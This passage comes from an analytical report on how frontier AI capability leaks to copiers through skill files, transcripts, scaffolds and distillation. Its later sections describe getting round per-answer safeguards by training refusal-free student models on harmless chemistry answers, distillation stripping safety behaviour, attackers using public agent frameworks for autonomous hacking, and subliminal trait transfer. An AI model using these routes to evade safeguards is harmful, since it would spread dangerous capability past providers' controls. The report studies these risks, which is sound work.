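A copier can also use a stronger model's work without training anything, by putting it in another model's prompt. The prompt might include a worked solution, notes from earlier attempts or a skill file. A skill file contains written instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent reads when it needs them.

*SkillsBench* (2026) measures how much skill files help. Curated files raised the success rate by 18.2 to 24.8 points in three combinations of model and scaffold. The researchers also had each model write its own skill files in one session, then solve the task in a fresh session with only those files. This lowered the success rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with no files. *FinSkillBench* (2026) likewise found that self-written skills for investment tasks rarely improved accuracy, though nearly all the models loaded them.

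The results with self-written files show that the benefit comes from the content of the curated files, not simply from having instructions. *SoK* (2026), a survey that draws on an earlier version of SkillsBench, reports that smaller models with curated skills can match or beat larger ones without them. Focused files of moderate length raised scores by 18.8 points, while exhaustive ones lowered them by 2.9.

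The gains shrink when agents have to find the right skill file themselves. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents searched a collection of 34,000 skills. Their performance dropped substantially, and when the curated files were removed from the collection, it was close to that of agents with no skills.

These experiments mostly tested files that people had curated, so they don't measure how much a weak model would gain from a frontier model's notes. Luo and colleagues' test of readable reasoning in other models' prompts comes closer to measuring that. A leaked skill file would help only with the tasks it covers. Many skill files are already public, and *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) cites an analysis of 40,285 of them from a single website.

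### Where transcripts accumulate

Customers hold many of the transcripts, because an agent's commands often run on their machines and they need a record to check its work or find out what went wrong. Recording a transcript takes no special access. *DCAS* (2026) ran an open-weight model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, used an open-source program to log all the traffic between the two, and then published the transcripts.

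Companies between the customer and the developer, such as makers of coding tools and resellers of API access, handle every request and reply and can keep copies too. They may store them for billing or to improve their own products, and they could also sell them. Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought user transcripts. Companies also share agent data openly. NVIDIA's training set, for example, includes a small amount contributed by the AI search company Perplexity.

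Public transcript datasets are large. One, CoderForge-Preview, has 258,000 transcripts, including 103,000 failed runs, according to *SWE-Critix* (2026). Like the datasets that Zheng, Ludwig and their colleagues used, it comes from Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model, so it provides no evidence about private models.

Evaluators' releases cover more models, because evaluators publish transcripts so that others can check their scores. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a public collection of 5,000 transcripts from ten models, covering all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. A student model trained on these transcripts would have seen attempts at every problem, so its score on that test would be a poor measure of its ability.

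A developer can't recall transcripts that customers have saved or that others have downloaded in datasets. It also can't withhold an agent's actions the way it withholds reasoning, because the agent has to send them to do its work.

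## What scaffolds and prompts add to a fixed model

Some of the success recorded in any agent transcript is due to the scaffold, the prompts and software around the model. If the scaffold's contribution were large, a laboratory could keep its weights safe and still lose much of its lead through leaked prompts and software. Researchers can estimate this contribution by keeping the model fixed and changing the scaffold.

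### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to put such improvements on a single scale. Points on different tests are hard to compare, so they asked how much more computing power a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. They call this the compute-equivalent gain. In principle, finding it takes four steps:

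1. Train a model with an amount of compute C and measure its score.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique added.
3. Estimate the compute, C′, that would bring a plain model up to the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much on that test as five times the training compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than their own experiments. They usually looked for a case in which a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on the technique's gain. Toolformer, for example, is a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Its base model took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train, while GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, or 20 times as many. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates,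 so its gain on those tests was above 20. It showed no significant improvement on translation, although it had a translation tool.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting: a few solved examples | Over 26 on one language test, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting: asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10 times |
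| Tools: Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of question | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Tools: a web browser | Over 13 on question answering | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Scaffolding: an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Solution selection: choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5. The survey gives no figure for most scaffolds, because a bare language model can't play Minecraft or run a chemistry experiment at all, so there is no baseline for comparison.

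LATS, the only scaffold in the table with a figure, let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on short programming exercises, although GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train. It did this by exploring many partial solutions, which increased the compute used for each answer about 80-fold.

These figures describe the techniques of 2020 to 2023 and probably overstate what the same techniques would add now, since developers have trained step-by-step reasoning and tool use into the weights. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step prompts on newer models. Their measure also compares using a technique with not using it, and all the techniques they covered were already public. The effect of a leak is better measured by comparing the private scaffold with the best one that anyone can download.

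### A gap of 37 points on the same model

One of the largest recent differences between scaffolds comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

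| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Preserving the reasoning also cut the cost at the maximum setting from about $26,000 to $17,000. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra shows a similar gap, scoring 100% with the adapted scaffold and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

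The better scaffold keeps reasoning the model has already done and contains no strategy for the games, so most of the gap probably comes from the model losing that reasoning under the other scaffold. A rival would gain little by copying the better scaffold, since ARC Prize has publicly documented both and the preserved reasoning comes from OpenAI's model.

A scaffold that anyone can download has produced an even larger jump with another model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's open-source software, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The software recorded every move in a searchable file and let the model write and run its own programs, and the model wrote 734 of them across 25 games. The two scores probably come from different sets of games, and a model with programming tools faces an easier task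 than one without them.

### Coding agents

In coding, where companies have put the most work into scaffolds, the differences between good ones are small. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code, the open-source product OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open program that gives the model only a command line. They also repeated many runs unchanged, because scores vary from run to run even with the same model and scaffold.

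The agents had no internet access. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, which could easily have been mistaken for the ability to write the fix themselves.

These are some of the results on the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified. Each number is the count of problems solved in one complete run.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
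|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

No scaffold was consistently best. At the median, switching scaffolds changed the outcome on 13% of these problems, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold, while switching models changed the outcome on 26%. On a larger set of 445 easier problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

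Some combinations of model and scaffold did show real differences. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. Costs varied more than scores. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode, with no detectable improvement. A rival might therefore learn more from a good scaffold about saving money than about solving harder problems.

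*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%, though one model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. The model's share was probably small because the three models were close in ability, so it doesn't show that the choice of model hardly matters in general.

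METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared commercial coding tools with its own general-purpose scaffolds (METR, 2026). It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in a very simple loop in 50.7% of random resamples of the data. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5% of resamples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

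METR's agents worked alone, though, while people mostly use the commercial tools interactively. METR also thought its versions of these tools could be improved a little, and that a model trained specifically for Codex might do better in Codex than GPT-5.

### Why other studies find large effects

Some comparisons report gaps of 30 points or more between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold built for software repair and 34% in a general one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12% after the same change. *Mingbird* (2026) mentions effects of up to 28 points on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks.

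A bad scaffold can greatly lower a model's score. Liu and Han describe a study in which the same model and scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a complete one, because the minimal connection didn't pass the model's work through properly. Pan and colleagues' untrained Qwen model likewise did far better in a scaffold that led it through fixed stages.

These results are compatible with the near-ties in coding. A poor scaffold can waste most of a model's ability and a competent one recovers it, but further engineering seems to add little. Competent scaffolds for coding are free, so a leaked scaffold would be worth more in a field without a good public one, or to someone who can't tell a good scaffold from a bad one.

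It is less clear whether weak models depend more on their scaffolds than strong ones do. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds and used two measures of success. On one measure, weaker models' scores varied much more between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73 between average score and variation), but on the other the correlation was a negligible +0.16.

### Scaffolds built by a stronger model

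A strong model can write a scaffold for a weaker one, which might transfer ability to the weaker model without any training. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, using 3,900 questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. Each builder model received a 5% sample of the questions with answers and could write any combination of prompts and code. GPT-5.4-mini then used the resulting scaffold to answer the full set.

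| Set-up | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 48.8% |
| Scaffold built by GPT-5.4-mini itself | 68.1% |
| Scaffold built by Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.6% |
| Scaffold built by GPT-5.5 | 87.5% |
| Scaffold designed by people | 93.9% |
| *GPT-5.4 alone* | 61.9% |

Scaffolds written by GPT-5.5 raised the small model's score by 38.7 points on average, and the best of them brought it to 91.2%. But scaffolds the small model wrote for itself added 19.3 points, so half of the gain didn't require a stronger model. A scaffold that people had designed for this type of question did better than any of the automatic ones.

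The starting score may also be too low. GPT-5.4-mini got 41% on one group of questions with two possible answers, which is worse than guessing. That suggests it consistently misread the questions or answered in the wrong format, and every scaffold included code to enforce the format.

Much of the remaining gain came from ordinary programs working out the answers. In one group of questions, the answer depends on whether a character saw something change. Some builders noticed this and wrote rules for it, and GPT-5.5's scaffolds scored 100%. Such a program contains some of the stronger model's insight, but it would be useless for anything else. Qian and colleagues also tried Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started at 76.1%. It gained 11 points overall but did slightly worse with scaffolds on the two groups it had handled best without them.

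Scaffolds for broader agent work bring smaller gains when transferred to other models. *AutoSaddler* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to optimise several scaffolds for assistant tasks, then ran them with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The best one raised Haiku's success rate from 30.0% to 35.6%, while another left it at 30.2%. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports larger gains on command-line tasks from a scaffold developed with GPT-5.3-Codex. Six other models improved by an average of 9.8 points, with gains ranging from 3.8 for GPT-4.1 to 23.3 for GLM-5. But the held-out set had only 18 tasks, so each task accounts for more than 5 points.

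Transcripts transfer poorly between scaffolds, which gives a copier another reason to want the original scaffold. Liu and Han cite losses of up to 29 points when trained models move to a different scaffold, while untrained models vary far less. A leak of both the transcripts and the scaffold would then be worth more than their separate gains suggest.

### Small models and the flaws credited to Mythos

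Finding software flaws is a dangerous skill that people have long broken down into stages, so it is a natural place for a scaffold to make up for a weaker model. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted access and showcased serious flaws that the model had found in well-tested software. The security company AISLE sells a competing system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder and chief scientist, Fort, argued that the advantage in this field lies in "the system, not the model".

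AISLE isolated the relevant code for each showcased flaw and gave it to small, cheap or open-weight models, with some background and sometimes a hint about what to consider. The models had no tools and could not explore the codebase. All eight found a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that had gone unnoticed for 17 years. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied much more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, where only one model recovered the full explanation.

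A reader then tried one of the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE repeated this check with six of the models and published the results:

| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Called the repaired code safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
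| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |

The models raised a false alarm in 12 of 18 attempts on the repaired code. This makes the perfect detection score much less impressive, since a program that called everything vulnerable would also have achieved it. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time on both versions, and it also solved the harder problem.

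A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that AISLE had removed the hardest step. Finding a flaw in a large codebase is very different from judging whether a single piece of code is flawed. False alarms make the search harder still. Suppose five of a program's 10,000 functions contain serious flaws. A model that catches all five but also flags two-thirds of the safe functions would produce nearly 6,700 reports. The false-alarm rate on ordinary functions is probably much lower than on the repaired FreeBSD code, which closely resembles vulnerable code, but even a 1% rate would mean about 100 false reports for five real ones.

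Fort accepts that models would do no better than this in a fully autonomous search, and probably worse. He replies that a good scaffold isolates promising pieces of code, gives them to the model with the right background, and checks the reports that come back. Cheap models can read everything, which makes up for weaker judgement about where to look. He adds that Anthropic's scaffold also ranks files and runs many copies of the model in parallel. He thinks the false alarms show why the scaffold matters.

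This is a reasonable account of how such a system could work, but the April test doesn't show that AISLE's scaffold can supply the missing steps. AISLE's later evidence from whole codebases is stronger. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company found 20 of the 23 new flaws disclosed in three releases of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the world's web traffic. For April's release, public records credit AISLE with five flaws. They also credit Anthropic with one of those five, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. Axios reports in *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) that AISLE also found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data.

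Independent maintainers confirmed these flaws, so AISLE can find serious ones without Mythos. But credits are a poor measure of relative ability because they also depend on where each company looked, when and for how long. Nor do they separate the scaffold's contribution from that of the models or AISLE's staff. AISLE has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and these reports include no test of the same model with and without AISLE's system. If Fort is right about the system, a thief should target AISLE's scaffold.

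### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from turning that flaw into a working attack (an exploit). It combines about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploit building, and finds Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, and more searching with an older model might also have found many of these flaws. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, which other AI tools had already checked, but only one was real, and it was minor.

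Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws probably comes mainly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. AISLE relies on its scaffold for much of this work. A stronger model may therefore do some of the checking that a weaker model needs a scaffold to do, which would make a leaked scaffold more useful to someone with a weaker model.

Fort concedes that Mythos is ahead in building exploits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, also found significant improvement in simulated attacks that take many steps. When AISLE asked the open models about building exploits, they reasoned fluently about how an attack might work, but none found the step that made the exploit Anthropic showcased work. Some proposed alternatives, which AISLE did not test. Fort expects the gap to narrow once the open models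 have tools and can try things out.

Meserole (2026), by contrast, told the US Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that the newest models' hacking skills follow a long-standing trend. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. His evidence was mainly about general programming and finding flaws, so it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's result for exploits. The evidence as a whole suggests that a good scaffold can provide much of what is needed to find flaws, while skill at building exploits depends more on the weights.

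### Attack scaffolds that anyone can download

Anthropic says publicly available agent frameworks now reproduce much of the scaffolding for largely autonomous hacking, so criminals don't have to steal it. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a way of running these attacks that the company first documented in November 2025, in a suspected state-sponsored campaign. By September 2026, it had seen the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals.

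General coding tools can serve the same purpose. One suspected Russian espionage group in the report used Claude Code to automate much of its work, and its human operators stepped in mainly to refine the instruction files that guided the model.

Anthropic doesn't say how much better a model performs in these frameworks than in a plain loop, so this is evidence that the scaffolds are available, but it doesn't measure how much they add. It also suggests that hiding scaffolds would do little to stop such attackers. They still needed a capable model, and because they used Claude, Anthropic had a chance to detect and disrupt them. An attacker who runs an open-weight model in the same framework doesn't have to go through a provider.

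### The exposure of Claude Code's source

In late March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its best-known scaffold. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), version 2.1.88 included a debugging file that anyone could use to reconstruct the original program. The researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file on March 31 and posted about it on X.

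The file revealed about 512,000 lines of code. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic quickly withdrew the package, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies. In a statement quoted by TechSpot, Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the exposed material included the agent's architecture, tool connections and execution logic. A competitor could have studied how Anthropic divides work between agents or shortens long conversations, and found unannounced features. The code contained no weights, because Claude Code runs on the customer's machine and calls the model through an API.

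Outsiders already knew some of this, because customers had the program in scrambled form and anyone who logged its traffic could read the prompts and tool descriptions it sent. Liu and Han measured these at 16,600 tokens per request, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

None of these reports on the leak includes a measured gain by a competitor, though VentureBeat called it a "strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property". Comparisons using the same model make a large gain unlikely. A month before the leak, METR found no advantage for Claude Code with Opus 4.5. In Liu and Han's tests, mini-SWE-agent did about as well as Claude Code with a tiny fraction of the instructions. Opus 5 also scored within one problem of its usual result on the 45 hardest problems when it ran in a Claude Code release from a year earlier, though 45 problems are too few to rule out a difference of several points.

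In August, a rival, Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, said its own scaffold beat Claude Code by 2.4 points with GLM-5.3. Liu and Han cite the claim without suggesting that Zhipu used the exposed code, and they note that ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points. The code would more plausibly have saved competitors engineering time or helped them improve long sessions with a human user, and neither benefit would appear in these scores.

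## Hazardous chemistry learned from harmless answers

Safeguards mostly work on one request at a time. The model declines a dangerous question or a filter blocks a dangerous answer, while harmless answers go through. Someone can collect thousands of those answers and train another model on them. If the training also made the second model better at dangerous tasks, safeguards on individual answers would protect less than they seem to. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested this in chemistry by training open-weight models on a private model's answers to permitted questions.

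### The experiment

The test consisted of eight tasks related to chemical weapons from an earlier study of Anthropic's filters. The training questions were about making ordinary organic compounds. To keep hazardous compounds out of the training questions, the researchers had a Claude model rate each compound three times for possible misuse and dropped any that averaged more than 2 out of 5. Any improvement on the eight tasks therefore had to come from harmless chemistry.

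The main teacher model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was good at chemistry but normally refused dangerous tasks. The students were versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma modified to never refuse, but they were weak at chemistry. The researchers defined 100% as the score Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached on the eight tasks when it did answer.

On the measure that compares answers in detail, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap to Claude, and the smallest student, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 24.7%. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% on the measure that counts technical keywords. The textbook and self-written baselines fell well short of this.

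The researchers also varied the teacher and the subject of the training answers. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B on the detailed comparison:

| Teacher | Subject of the training answers | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Making harmless organic compounds | 71.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hazardous chemistry | 50.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Making harmless organic compounds (main dataset) | 38.8% |
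| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Making harmless organic compounds (second dataset) | 33.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Other organic chemistry | 28.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Biology | 16.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Inorganic chemistry | 11.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Making inorganic compounds | 7.4% |

The second harmless dataset is the fair comparison for the hazardous dataset, which left out every answer that mentioned a substance from the eight tasks. Restricting the copier to harmless answers reduced the gain by about a third, from 50.9% to 33.7%. Filters on the private model's outputs did not prevent the gain.

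The fall-off in more distant fields suggests that providers would need to restrict only a fairly narrow area. This is mildly encouraging for them, but the area still includes a lot of ordinary chemistry with legitimate uses.

A newer teacher made more difference than the safeguards did. With harmless answers from Claude Opus 4, the student recovered 71.1% of the gap, more than it did with hazardous answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That figure still uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the 100% mark, and Opus 4 is stronger, so the student must have recovered a smaller share of the gap to Opus 4. Even so, the same open-weight model closed most of the gap to a private model that had been among the best less than a year earlier.

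More data helped on some tasks and not on others. Some scores levelled off after 500 examples, while others were still rising at 10,000.

### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge

To test whether training had taught Llama new facts, the researchers checked 40 answers to each of four tasks for a valid overall route to the product. After training, the share of answers with a valid route rose from zero to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to zero on another, and barely changed on the other two.

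The researchers conclude that training on harmless chemistry can give a model dangerous facts it lacked, but the evidence is thin. A model that finds the right route in 2% of attempts has about a 45% chance of missing it in all 40, so the original Llama may already have been able to produce the route, but only rarely. The gains also tended to be smallest on the tasks that depend most on knowing such a route. Most of the improvement probably came from greater general competence in chemistry, such as giving more accurate and complete details, rather than from facts about weapons.

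The experiment has no open-weight teacher for comparison. The best open-weight models are now well ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so someone who wanted a better chemistry model today could collect answers from one of those or use it directly. The danger from a private model's harmless answers therefore depends on how far it is ahead of open-weight models in chemistry. Kaunismaa and colleagues worry most about a frontier model that far exceeds some dangerous threshold, because a student could cross the threshold while still much weaker than its teacher.

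Kaunismaa and colleagues tested only chemistry. In slides about the study, they leave open whether the method would work in fields that depend more on factual knowledge, such as biology.

### How far to trust the grades

For each task, the researchers identified three or four subgoals and collected reference answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded the student's answers by comparing them with the references on each subgoal. Scores ran from 0 to 8, with 4 meaning equal quality.

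To check this method, experts on chemical weapons read 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks and chose the more effective answer in each pair. The detailed comparison matched their choices 88% of the time. This is reassuring, but the pairs came from models of very different strength, so many of the choices may have been easy. Matching the experts on which answer is better also doesn't show that the grader correctly measures how much better it is, and the gap recovered depends on the size of that difference.

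A second check used expert-vetted, published procedures for making harmless compounds. These procedures should score higher on a good measure than a model's attempts at the same task.

| Source of the procedure | Detailed comparison (0 to 8) | Keywords present |
|---|---|---|
| Published article | 4.6 | About 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.6 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.8 | About 40% |

The detailed comparison ranked them sensibly, but keyword counting rated the published procedures no higher than Llama's and far below Claude's. The keywords came from a Claude model's answers, so answers score higher partly for sounding like Claude, which the students were trained to do. The 61.5% figure is therefore much less credible than the 38.8%. The detailed comparison could have a milder form of the same bias, since Claude wrote some of its reference answers.

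Even the better measure missed about half of the errors that the researchers planted, and in chemistry a single error can make a whole procedure fail. If a procedure has 20 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get the whole procedure right 12% of the time. At 95% per step, that rises to 36%. A small improvement in the text can therefore make a large practical difference, or none if one fatal mistake remains, and a score averaged over subgoals can't distinguish these cases.

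Nobody carried out any of the procedures. The 100% mark represents only the quality of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's text, which scored well below working procedures on the harmless compounds. A student model that recovered the whole gap might therefore still write instructions that fail.

### Beginners in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found in a randomised trial that the gap between good advice and practical success can be large. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had internet access, and the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

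Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the others), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the later tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

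Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Too few people finished the tasks for a more precise estimate. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

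The participants' chat logs suggest that the benefit was modest because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. The models' instructions for growing cells were usable. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos can show careful handling. Between the second week and the last, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

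These participants had access to the frontier models themselves, and a student model that recovers 39% of the gap to an older Claude would presumably have helped them less. But current models are much stronger than those of mid-2025, and a trained chemist could notice and correct errors that a beginner would follow. The trial also covered biology and provided a fully equipped laboratory. The trial is a good reason not to treat a 39% gain in text quality as a 39% gain in dangerous ability, but it doesn't establish that the practical gain is small for everyone.

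### Whether refusals travel with skill

The chemistry experiment can't show whether a student inherits its teacher's safeguards, because all the students were models that never refuse. Most copiers would start from an ordinary open-weight model, which has some safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards, but the company reports no test of this.

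The claim is plausible because people who train a model on another model's outputs usually discard the refusals. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models did learn to decline some requests, but their training data included refusals by ChatGPT.

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model, for about $12. The trained Llama gave unsafe answers to 86% of 50 dangerous medical requests, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for Llama before the training. Meditron had few safeguards to pass on, so the more important result is that the training removed much of Llama's existing caution.

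Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, found similar losses in three model families. They trained small models on a larger relative's output probabilities and on the answers supplied with a set of ordinary instructions. For comparison, they also trained the same models on the supplied answers alone, without a teacher. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, using the test on which each distilled student got worst:

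| Student | Before training | With a teacher | Without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 40% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16% | 51% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18% | 31% | 32% |

Training without a teacher made Gemma and Qwen as unsafe as distillation did, so their loss of safety comes mainly from further training on material without refusals, whoever wrote it. Llama, however, became considerably less safe with a teacher than without one. The losses also varied across tests, and on AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, every distilled student still resisted at least 94% of attempts. Formatting the training text differently reduced the loss in most cases, but the students then improved less at following ordinary instructions.

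*DART* (2026) describes a student model that learned its teacher's reasoning but not the constraints that kept the teacher's answers safe. The paper's hypothesis, which fits these results, is that distillation may pass on explicit knowledge of a task while losing implicit limits on behaviour.

A product's safeguards also depend on what its developer adds after any copying. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, which makes Kimi, of training on Claude's outputs, but weak safeguards are not evidence of this because a developer can leave them out of any model. The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the results can't be used to compare how readily the products refuse.

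### A student of a censored model

Political censorship is a cleaner test of inheritance because an American student model starts without the behaviour a Chinese teacher might pass on. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) ran this test for the company CTGT in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, training GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash.

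They then asked matched pairs of questions, one politically sensitive in China and one not. For instance, they paired a question about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward with one about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Models from four American laboratories scored every answer for censorship on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference in scores between the two kinds of question separates censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss grim subjects.

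| Model | Sensitive in China | Matched question | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on DeepSeek's outputs | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |

These figures cover 76 pairs about core political topics. Another 76 pairs concerned politically significant economic events, such as the freezing of deposits at Chinese rural banks. Over all 152 pairs, DeepSeek's gap was 32 points, while GPT-OSS-120B's was between 2 and 4 points with or without the training.

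The censorship did not transfer, but this was an easy test to pass. The training material was about finance, so DeepSeek had little occasion to censor anything. Yu and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-OSS-120B on its own corrected work, and it did just as well at financial reasoning as the version trained on DeepSeek's. The student may have learned very little that was specific to DeepSeek, which would have left little chance for the censorship to transfer. Training on DeepSeek's answers to general questions about history and politics would be a much harder test.

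CTGT was promoting its own finance models in the same article and had an interest in showing that they were free of censorship. But it published its questions, scoring rules and code, so others can check the result.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Sometimes a trait passes from teacher to student even though the training data appears to have nothing to do with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment as follows:

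1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
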